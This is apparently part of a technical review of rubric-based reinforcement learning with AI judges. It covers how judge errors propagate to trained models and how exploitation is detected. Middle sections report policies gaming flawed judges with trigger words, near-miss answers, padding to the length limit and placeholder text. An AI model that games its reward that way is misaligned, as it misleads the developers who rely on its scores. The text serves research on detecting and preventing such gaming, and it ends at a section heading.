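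The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts marginally more, at 0.605 and 0.603, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.535. The experts scored slightly higher than all three models on macro F1. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini for the benchmark because it was cheaper to run. Their figures combine law with finance, and false positives with false negatives, so a judge that is too lenient about legal errors could still have produced them.

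In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Experts wrote 80 tasks, each requiring a report of several pages, and a rubric for each. They then graded reports by o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Two more experts in the same field regraded 1,127 of the decisions. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.912, which is close to perfect agreement.

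GPT-4.1 was a judge in all three tests:

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-4.1 with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medicine | Macro F1 0.709 | Split on 22.5% of cases |
| PRBench | Law and finance | Macro F1 0.802 | Macro F1 0.813, kappa 0.589 |
| ProfBench | Physics, chemistry, finance, consulting | Macro F1 0.763 | Fleiss' kappa 0.912 |

GPT-4.1 looks as good as an expert on PRBench and clearly worse than one on ProfBench, although its scores on the two are similar. The difference is mostly that experts agreed with each other more on ProfBench, perhaps because its criteria are easier for people to apply. One criterion, for example, is whether a report states that breaching a liquidity policy could harm the credit rating of a fund for vaccines. Reviewers also marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. But PRBench's writers had to produce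 single, objective criteria too, so this is at best part of the explanation.

The ProfBench results also show why a developer should check a judge's performance in each subject. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro F1 of 0.79 overall, but its scores ranged from 0.87 in physics and 0.83 in consulting to 0.72 in finance and 0.70 in chemistry. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 0.90 in physics and 0.68 in chemistry. Either judge's average is well above its score in chemistry, so it would mislead someone planning to train a chemistry model.

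Wang and colleagues also checked for favouritism by comparing how many criteria the judge and the experts credited for each model's reports. GPT-4.1 scored all three models about 5 percentage points higher than the experts did, a uniform bias that GRPO would cancel out. GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, scored o3's reports 14.5 points too low but Grok 4's only 0.7 points too low. If a policy's answers varied in the same ways as those reports, such a judge could reward the wrong ones for reasons unrelated to their content.

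Wang and colleagues subtracted this favouritism from macro F1 to get an overall score. The openly available GPT-OSS-120B, with its reasoning effort adjusted to the subject, tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro on this score, and testing it cost $0.70 instead of $41.46. Training can take millions of the judge's decisions, so the difference in cost would soon add up.

Published false-positive and false-negative rates are harder to find. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automated rewards, cites a weak judge with false-positive rates of 10.3% on medical rubrics and 19.8% on science rubrics. Those rates come from comparing the judge with stronger AI models, not with human experts.

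### When the experts disagree

If two experts disagree about a criterion, even a perfect judge can't match both. In *JHealthBench-L*, the two physicians gave the same decision on 75.6% of the 911 criteria that both had graded, with a kappa of 0.51. Suppose that every criterion has a right answer and that each physician finds it with the same probability *q*, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

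$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.756$$

and *q* is about 0.86. On these assumptions, a perfect judge would match one physician's decisions only 86% of the time, and a judge that scored 76% would be about as accurate as a physician. A score of 95% against a single physician would be a reason to check whether the grading was really blind.

Raw agreement can also overstate how much experts agree, because they may approve most of a rubric without agreeing on what is wrong with the rest. When the same physicians reviewed the wording and content of 1,020 criteria, both approved 955, and at least one objected to each of the other 65. Hisada and colleagues report raw agreement of 93.7%, or about 956 criteria, so the physicians gave the same verdict on only about one of the 65 criteria that drew an objection.

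Unusually strict or lenient physicians explain little of the disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in grades to differences between physicians, 15.8% to the criterion, and the remaining 81.8% to the particular case or chance. When they removed the decisions of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They also could not identify any specialty that was clearly more contentious than another.

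Developers can reduce the disagreement caused by missing information. Questions that lacked context or had ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Physicians can apparently agree that an answer handles an open question well, but they struggle to agree when they don't know the patient's age or other medicines. Adding such details to the training questions should therefore help a little, but most of the disagreement would remain because missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation.

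A second panel can show whether the judge has just picked up one group's habits. Zheng and colleagues tested automated judges for ClinConsensus against two groups of physicians, each of which made 82,500 decisions on the same answers. One group had 80 residents, who are still in training, and ten attending physicians. The other had 45 doctors who were more senior. If a judge agreed with the first group much more than the second, a developer would have to decide whose standards the policy should learn.

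The judge's errors are clearest on criteria where the experts agree with each other, so it makes sense to report those errors separately. If the experts still disagree after discussing a criterion, neither decision by the judge is plainly wrong, and the developer can rewrite the criterion or leave it out of the reward.

### Why a passed test expires

An audit tests the judge on the policy's current answers, but training then changes those answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the answering model became stronger.

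In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions and then judge all the answers. The judges saw the question and the proposed solution, but no reference answer. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from a harder set of problems.

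The pattern held for nearly all the judges, and in general knowledge and verbal reasoning as well as mathematics. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the kinds of mistakes that models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious errors. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution reads well even though the answer is wrong. In a medical answer, the equivalent might be correct arithmetic applied to the wrong formula.

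GPT-4o was better than the small Qwen2.5-7B at catching errors by weak models, but its advantage shrank as the answering models improved. Judges also tended to work out their own solution and compare the answer with it, which caused errors on hard problems. On those problems, 39.1% of wrong rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own solution. A reference answer or a good rubric should reduce such errors by giving the judge the facts.

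The study is more a warning than a prediction, because it compares separate models, whereas training would produce successive versions of one policy, and none of the judges had a rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that some learned reward models lose accuracy as training proceeds, but they regard a similar decline in judges with a reference answer as a hypothesis.

Such a decline might not show up in overall agreement at all. Suppose that after training, the policy's answers in the earlier example meet 180 of the 200 criteria. The judge still rejects 8.3% of these, or 15, but it now credits 10 of the 20 that the answers miss. It agrees with the experts on 87.5% of the criteria, slightly more than before, even though its false-positive rate has risen from 20% to 50%. Kappa, however, falls from 0.73 to about 0.38.

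Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. The later audit needs a larger sample because a better policy leaves fewer criteria unmet. With only 20 unmet criteria, the margin of error on the 50% estimate is about 22 points either way. To collect 80 unmet criteria again, the experts would have to grade 800 criteria instead of 200.

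## How the judge's errors reach the trained model

The judge in the worked example wrongly credited 20% of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 8.3% of the met ones. How much such errors harm the policy depends on what causes them. Some are random, as when the judge misses a warning in one answer but catches the same warning in the next. Others follow a feature that the policy can learn to produce, as when a judge credits any answer that sounds confident. A judge can also be wrong about the field. If its training data contained an outdated dose, it will credit that dose every time and mark down answers that give the current one.

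*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, so the judge's error rates stay the same throughout training. The probability of a systematic error also depends on the question or the wording of the answer, so its rate can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid it.

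### Why random errors scale the signal by J

Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 for a single criterion. Let *c* be 1 if an answer really meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and let *a* and *b* be the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. An answer that meets the criterion earns 1 − *b* on average, and one that doesn't earns *a*. In one formula,

$$E[r \mid c] = a + (1 - a - b)\,c = a + Jc$$

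GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant *a*. What remains is the difference between good and bad answers, and it has shrunk from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

With rates of 20% and 8.3%, answers that meet the criterion earn 0.917 on average and the others earn 0.20, so *J* is about 0.72. Statisticians call *J* Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that credits right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that credits wrong answers more often.

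A judge with a good *J* can still give most of its rewards to wrong answers. If a judge credits 92% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and only 10 of 100 answers to a hard question are right, it credits about 9 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Training still favours the right answers, because each is more likely to be credited. But in this example the errors also increase the standard deviation of the rewards, and GRPO divides by that standard deviation. In a very large group, the difference in advantage between right and wrong answers falls to 48% of what a perfect judge would produce. If 60 of the 100 answers are right, it falls only to 73%.

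The formula also works for a weighted rubric if the judge has the same error rates on every criterion. If the rates differ, each criterion's official weight is in effect multiplied by its own *J*. In the earlier example, the false-positive rate was 45% for doses and 12% for everything else. With a false-negative rate of 8.3% for both, *J* is 0.47 for doses and 0.80 for the rest. Meeting a dose criterion therefore raises the average reward less than 60% as much as meeting a non-dose criterion with the same official weight.

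Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does over a whole training run. Let *p* be the probability that the policy answers a given question wrongly. In their simplest model it changes at the rate

$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,[\,p(1-p)\,]^2$$

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything apart from *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction. If it is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, and a judge with *J* = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. The title refers to this result: as long as *J* is above zero, random errors change the rate of learning but not its fate.

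That conclusion assumes no penalty for moving away from the original model, but GRPO often includes one. With a penalty, the policy settles where the push from the reward balances the pull back towards the original model. A lower *J* weakens that push, so some wrong answers remain however long training lasts.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write Python programs and randomly changed the results of the automatic tests that supplied the reward. Before training, the model could solve about 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives averages of five runs.

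| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The judge in the second row is close to the one in the worked example, and the policy trained with it gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 with perfect rewards. Training ended after 1,410 steps, so the results can't show whether the noisier runs would have caught up. The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more damage than false negatives, although the difference is only 1.4 points.

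### How much noise training tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the most striking tolerance in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and right answers 0, which made *J* only 0.2. The model still peaked at 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. When they reversed the rewards on 50% of questions, which makes *J* zero, training failed.

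Another experiment in the same paper makes this less reassuring. The researchers rewarded the model for using stock phrases of careful reasoning, without checking its answers. Its score rose from about 5% to a peak of 70.2%. Most of the improvement on this test apparently didn't depend on rewarding correct answers, so the test is weak evidence of how well a model learns from noisy judgments of correctness.

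The model may also have seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each one, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes tests of the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorized. Correct rewards improved it steadily, but random or incorrect ones produced only small, unstable gains, and reversed rewards made its performance collapse.

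Models also differ in how much reward error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on only 30% of questions. *J* was 0.4, and according to the theory, errors should only slow learning when *J* is positive. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, examined the pattern of random errors more closely. They trained Qwen3 8B to write programs for problems with three unit tests each, much like a rubric with three criteria. With correct rewards, the model reached an average test score of 0.890 late in training. Reversing the results for a whole group of answers lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point at rates of up to 20%, and by about 2 points at 30%. However, the study used only 90 validation problems, and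 the confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing a whole group does relatively little harm because it turns every advantage into its opposite. At a 20% rate, the update points the right way 80% of the time and the wrong way 20% of the time, which leaves 60% of the signal on average. Errors on single answers do more harm. At a rate of only 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864 when the researchers reversed all the results for individual answers, and to 0.854 when they reversed individual test results. (The last two figures each come from two runs.) One reason may be that a single error creates differences where none exist. If all eight answers to a question are right and the judge rejects one, training will push down a correct answer. Reversing the whole group would leave all eight rewards equal, so the policy would learn nothing from them.

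Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that errors on single answers would barely matter, so they reversed the rewards for all answers to a question together. Their 40% figure may be too optimistic for a judge that grades each answer separately.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The policy started at 0.487 and reached a best score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges made different kinds of mistakes, so the results can't establish which mistakes caused the difference in scores.

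The study includes a small test in science, using GPQA's multiple-choice questions. Training raised the score from 0.540 to 0.600 with correct rewards and to 0.603 with rewards reversed in 30% of the groups. The similar scores are encouraging, but there was one run per setting, and a program can mark multiple-choice answers without an AI judge.

For open-ended questions, the closest evidence again comes from Lv and colleagues. They trained reward models on human ratings of helpfulness to accuracies of 65%, 75% and 85%, then used each model to train a policy. When GPT-4o compared the policies, the one trained with the 85% model had a net lead of only 4 percentage points over the one trained with the 75% model, but 25 points over the one trained with the 65% model. Low accuracy may not be the only reason the last policy did worse, because the 65% model also gave most answers similar scores,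 which would slow learning even if every ranking were right.

Errors by real judges can do more damage than random ones. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before training. A random error rate of 19% would leave *J* at 0.62, which is enough for steady improvement according to the theory. The extra harm probably comes from errors that aren't random.

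### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues built such errors into an automatic checker for arithmetic. The policy had to add and subtract decimal numbers. Because the researchers knew every correct answer, they could track the policy's real accuracy and the checker's error rates throughout training.

Systematic false negatives were fairly harmless. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the policy stopped using that format and then learned normally. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy learned to answer in Chinese when the checker rejected correct answers in English.

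False positives led to worse results. In one setting the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly all of the policy's wrong answers, because the policy had learned to get close and earned no extra reward for being exactly right. The policy's accuracy stopped improving but did not collapse, since getting close still requires most of the calculation.

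In another setting, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was a polite opening, the policy put it in front of mostly sound calculations, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was associated with programming, accuracy fell to 0.6% because the word led the policy to write code that it could not run, followed by a made-up result.

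Error rates measured before training would not have predicted these results. Accuracy could collapse even when the initial false-positive rate was very low. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides caused only a plateau, despite making more errors. For a medical model, this suggests that a judge that accepts slightly high doses but rejects slightly low ones could be more dangerous than a judge that accepts both.

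We can use *J* to explain the danger if we let its value change during training. The judge in the worked example starts with a *J* of 0.72. Suppose the policy learns a way of writing that always earns credit and uses it in all its wrong answers. The judge's false-positive rate rises to 100%, and *J* falls to −0.08. A correct answer written without this trick now earns 0.92 on average and an answer with it earns 1.0, so training favours the trick.

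GRPO can speed up this discovery, especially on hard questions. Suppose none of the policy's eight answers is right, but the judge wrongly credits one. The rewards are a single 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.331. The credited answer's advantage is

$$A = \frac{1 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx 2.65$$

On an easier question, the judge might credit six of the eight answers, including the wrong one. The mean is then 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each credited answer gets only 0.58. The same mistake pushes the policy about 4.6 times as hard on the difficult question. (As before, these figures divide by the number of answers. Software that divides by one less gives 2.47 and 0.54.)

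### Which flaw the policy exploits first

The policy learns only from the judge's flaws that its own outputs trigger. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) define a pattern's exposure as how often the policy produces it before training multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. They find that the policy exploits the pattern with the highest exposure first.

A judge might accept one kind of empty answer 40% of the time and another kind 95% of the time. If the policy writes the first kind 3% of the time and the second kind 0.2% of the time, then 1.2% of its answers earn a reward through the first flaw and 0.19% through the second. At 256 answers per training step, the first flaw yields about three rewards per step and the second about one every two steps. The policy should exploit the first flaw sooner, even though the judge rejects that kind of answer 60% of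 the time.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with seven judges, each of which compared the policy's answer with a reference answer. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2. In six further runs, they chose pairs of patterns so that the one with higher exposure had either a lower acceptance rate or a lower frequency, and the policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first each time.

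The judges' general accuracy did not predict how easy they were to exploit. The six judges that the researchers measured had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers) of between 93% and 99% on the policy's own answers. One was more accurate than its predecessor but also easier to exploit. A judge can therefore do well in an audit of ordinary answers and still have a serious flaw.

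All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The runs on easy problems produced none, which fits the difference in advantage. Medicine, law and science may be at particular risk because developers in these fields have reason to train on difficult questions. Adding questions that the policy can already partly answer would reduce the reward for a trick that happens to fool the judge.

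Exposure predicts only what happens early in training. Once one pattern appears in most of the policy's answers, a second can replace it if the policy still sometimes produces the second pattern and the judge accepts it more often. Fixing the judge's first flaw may also just leave the next one in place.

The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote the patterns on its own (19 of 174,760 answers), so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples that contained them. Without this fine-tuning, no run led to exploitation within 300 steps. Longer training or a more capable policy might reveal exploitation that arises naturally, but the product rule has little direct support in such cases.

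Egashira and colleagues provide some independent support. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments, the loss of accuracy followed the product of a trigger's initial frequency and its average advantage. A trigger that worked only half the time gave too little advantage for the policy to adopt it.

Some systematic errors teach the policy nothing it can reuse on other problems. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on programming problems whose original tests let some wrong programs through every time. These errors raised the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points, but on other problems the policy did only 0.20 points worse than one trained with far more thorough tests. The rate of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 steps.

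The 55 wrong programs that Zhang examined for one common type of error were all different. Each exploited a gap in the tests for one problem, so learning it did not help on the next problem. The average may still hide harm on particular problems. In one of the three model families, the policy improved less on problems whose tests had such gaps, but results from the other two families did not clearly confirm this.

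### False beliefs that the judge rewards

A judge's false belief about medicine resembles those gaps in the tests because it usually concerns one drug or one disease. It is more serious, though, because the judge rejects the right answer as well as accepting the wrong one. Suppose a judge has the wrong dose for 3 drugs out of 100 and makes no other mistakes. If half of the policy's answers on each drug are right, the judge agrees with the experts 97% of the time, and its overall *J* is 0.94. But *J* is −1 for those three drugs, so training pushes the policy towards the wrong dose for them as strongly as it does towards the right dose for the other 97.

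An average score on a medical benchmark would hardly register the change.

The policy may already share the judge's mistaken belief, since most language models learn from similar text. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the closest controlled experiment, which was in mathematics. The training answer key consisted of wrong answers that a model had produced. Training on these answers led to accuracy 8% to 10% lower than training on correct ones, and no better than rewarding the right format alone. The policy also solved fewer problems than policies trained on correct answers when given several attempts at each.

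Gupta and Joshi add that the accuracy loss grew with the share of wrong answers in the key, from 1.5 percentage points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. The policy did not collapse, perhaps because each wrong answer applied to only one problem. This fits Zhang's result. It also means that in medicine the damage might be limited to the drug in question, where a general test is unlikely to find it. The experiment measured accuracy on other problems, so it doesn't show how often the policy repeated a wrong answer it had learned.

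*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that a policy can inherit preferences. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 general questions, and fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, the students, on each set of answers. The same three large models then compared the students' answers to new questions.

The judges often favoured their own students. To measure this, the researchers compared the win rate a judge gave its own student with the average of the win rates both judges gave that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher. The bias is the average of this percentage for the two judges. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% with one type of student and 27.9% with the other. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to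 zero. The bias was larger for smaller students and for subjective questions, and it grew with the share of the training data that came from the related model.

The students had apparently picked up features of style, format or wording that the related judge tends to favour. This resembles self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own writing, except that another model wrote the text. But Li and colleagues trained the students on whole answers, not rewards. A reward carries much less information about the judge's style, so a policy trained on rewards has to find the preferred style by trial and error.

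If the same model supplies the rewards and grades the final tests, as in *Med-R³*, any preferences the policy has picked up from that model will look like improvements in the test results. A judge from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges shared so many errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

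In expert fields, there is little direct evidence that trained models inherit their judge's preferences. The closest example is the counselling policy trained on GPT-4o's preferences. Therapists preferred it too, so it seems to have inherited mostly good preferences. Like GPT-4o, it did not suggest a psychiatric assessment for the client with growing paranoia, but it might have left that out before training as well.

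None of these studies traces a specific medical or legal error from a judge into a policy. An experiment could test this by giving one judge outdated guidance on some drugs and current guidance on others, and giving a second judge current guidance on all of them. Researchers would train a policy with each judge, then have pharmacists check both policies' advice on all the drugs. A similar experiment in law could use overturned cases. Either experiment would show whether the policy repeats the judge's error and whether the error spreads to related questions.

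### From mathematics and code to expert fields

Most of the controlled results come from mathematics and programming because researchers in those fields know the true answer and can add errors at a chosen rate. The range of models is also narrow. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

The calculations carry over to other fields better than the measurements do. GRPO gives the only credited answer in a group of eight the same advantage whether the question is about algebra or heart failure, and *J* has the same meaning in both. But the amount of noise that a Qwen model tolerates on MATH-500 is not a safe limit for a medical policy. In mathematics, an answer with the wrong result may still contain mostly sound reasoning, and rewarding it can teach the policy something useful, which Lv and colleagues suggest is the reason for their results. In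 medicine, a wrong dose can make an otherwise good answer dangerous.

Published error rates suggest that systematic mistakes are a bigger worry than purely random ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak judge with false-positive rates of 10.3% in medicine and 19.8% in science had false-negative rates of only 6.8% and 4.4%. Its *J* was therefore about 0.83 in medicine and 0.76 in science, high enough for training to work well if the errors were random. But these rates were measured against the decisions of stronger AI models, so mistakes that all the models share count as correct. The true *J* could be lower, and for particular drugs or legal rules it could be negative.

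## Detecting a model that exploits its judge

The reward can rise because the policy is writing better answers or because it has found answers that the training judge overrates. To tell the two apart, a developer needs a second measure that training doesn't try to raise. The policy is probably improving if the judge's score and the second measure both rise, but it is probably exploiting the judge if the judge's score keeps rising while the second measure stalls or falls.

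### When the two measures diverge

The pattern is easiest to check in school mathematics, where researchers know the right answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on word problems, using judges that were given each solution but not the correct answer. With a judge of 3 billion parameters, the share of the smaller model's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% over 150 training steps, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 25%. A larger judge accepted a solution that had the correct number of pictures drawn by each of three children (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

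A second measure can stay flat even when the model isn't exploiting its judge. Wang also trained both models with correct rewards. The larger model gained 5.4 percentage points, so the judges probably explain why it made no clear progress when they supplied the rewards. The smaller model made no detectable gain even with correct rewards, so we can't infer much about the judges from its flat accuracy.

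In expert fields, the second measure is usually a stronger judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers to HealthBench Hard. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then declined while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. By then, every answer ran to the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

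Yang and colleagues ignore the size of the gap between the two judges' scores because one judge may be stricter. A constant difference in strictness can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. But the stronger judge's own errors could change as the policy's style changes, so even a clear divergence doesn't prove exploitation, though it is a reason to read the answers.

Testing on new questions doesn't make a measure independent if the same judge grades the answers. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that reward rose on both training and held-out questions, but it used the same judge for both. The paper acknowledges that neither people nor other judges checked the results.

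In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) report an extreme case of reward and accuracy diverging. They trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, using a formula rather than an AI judge. The reward climbed steadily, but accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. Most answers grew until they hit the length limit, which cut off the final line with the yes or no.

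Sahoo and Shenk tried to summarize the divergence between reward and correctness in single numbers. One is the correlation between the two over recent answers, which stayed near zero and so did not clearly show when the problem began. Another, the regret gap, is the gain in reward minus the gain that the improvement in correctness would justify. It uses the first tenth of training to estimate how the two normally move together, but they may not move together even then. Plotting reward and correctness over the course of training is simpler and loses less information.

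### A weak judge and a strong one

The most detailed study of this problem in expert fields is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field they trained it twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the strong judge was the openly available GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded test answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as rewards.

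To choose the judges, the researchers compared several candidates' judgments with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 questions in each field.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrong credits, medicine | Wrong credits, science | Wrong rejections, medicine | Wrong rejections, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
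| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The paper calls these errors false-positive and false-negative rates, but the three figures for each judge and field add up to about 100%. The errors are therefore shares of all criteria, and the usual error rates must be higher. This means the previous section's *J* values for GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, are too high at about 0.83 in medicine and 0.76 in science. If the answers met about 30% of the criteria, roughly what the panel found for the untrained policy on test questions, then GPT-4o-mini credited 15% of the unmet medical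 criteria and rejected 23% of the met ones, so *J* was about 0.63. In science, it would have credited 28% of the unmet criteria and rejected 15% of the met ones, so *J* would be about 0.57.

Random errors at these rates would slow training without stopping it. But when the weak judge provided the reward, its score rose sharply while the panel's soon levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, then stayed between 36% and 38%. In science, it rose from 30.2% to 35.7% by the same step and went no higher. When the strong judge provided the reward, its score and the panel's rose together.

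The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450, still above its starting score. The paper reports that it lost 25% of its gain, but these scores imply about 20%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%.

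### The exploitation rate

A stalled panel score could mean that the policy has stopped changing, or that it is still gaining credit but for the wrong things. To distinguish these cases, Mahmoud and colleagues look at the criteria that the training judge has just begun to credit. Every 25 steps, the policy answers the same 300 test questions, and the researchers compare the judge's decisions with those from the previous check:

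$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

Take the question about warfarin and ibuprofen again. At step 100, the judge credits the reply only for not telling the person to stop taking warfarin. At step 125 it credits the other three criteria as well:

| Newly credited criterion | Weight | Panel models that agree |
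|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen because of the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Names a safer painkiller | 0.7 | 0 of 3 |
| Explains that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach | 0.3 | 1 of 3 |

The new credits weigh 2.0 in total, and the panel unanimously rejects 0.7 of that, so the exploitation rate is 35%. If a majority were enough to reject a credit, the rate would be 50%. The criterion about stopping warfarin doesn't count because the judge had already credited it at step 100.

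With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the whole panel thought most of what the judge newly rewarded was absent or wrong. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies had the same problem with the weak judge. In medical runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel scored their answers higher overall.

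A rising rate doesn't prove that the policy is getting better at fooling the judge. As real improvements run out, mistakes will make up more of the new credits even if the judge errs no more often than before. The rate is most convincing alongside the other evidence. In these runs, the panel's score had stalled and the HealthBench score had slipped.

### What the judges got wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each error, and a smaller model sorted them into three types.

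In 36.0% of cases, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, as the lenient judge did in the bicarbonate example. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported, such as a recommendation without the required reason. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer was on the right subject but didn't make the required point. For example, it might discuss a drug's risks without mentioning the one that the criterion names.

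The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. This suggests that a rubric criterion with several parts will lead to grading errors whichever model grades it.

### How far to trust the panel

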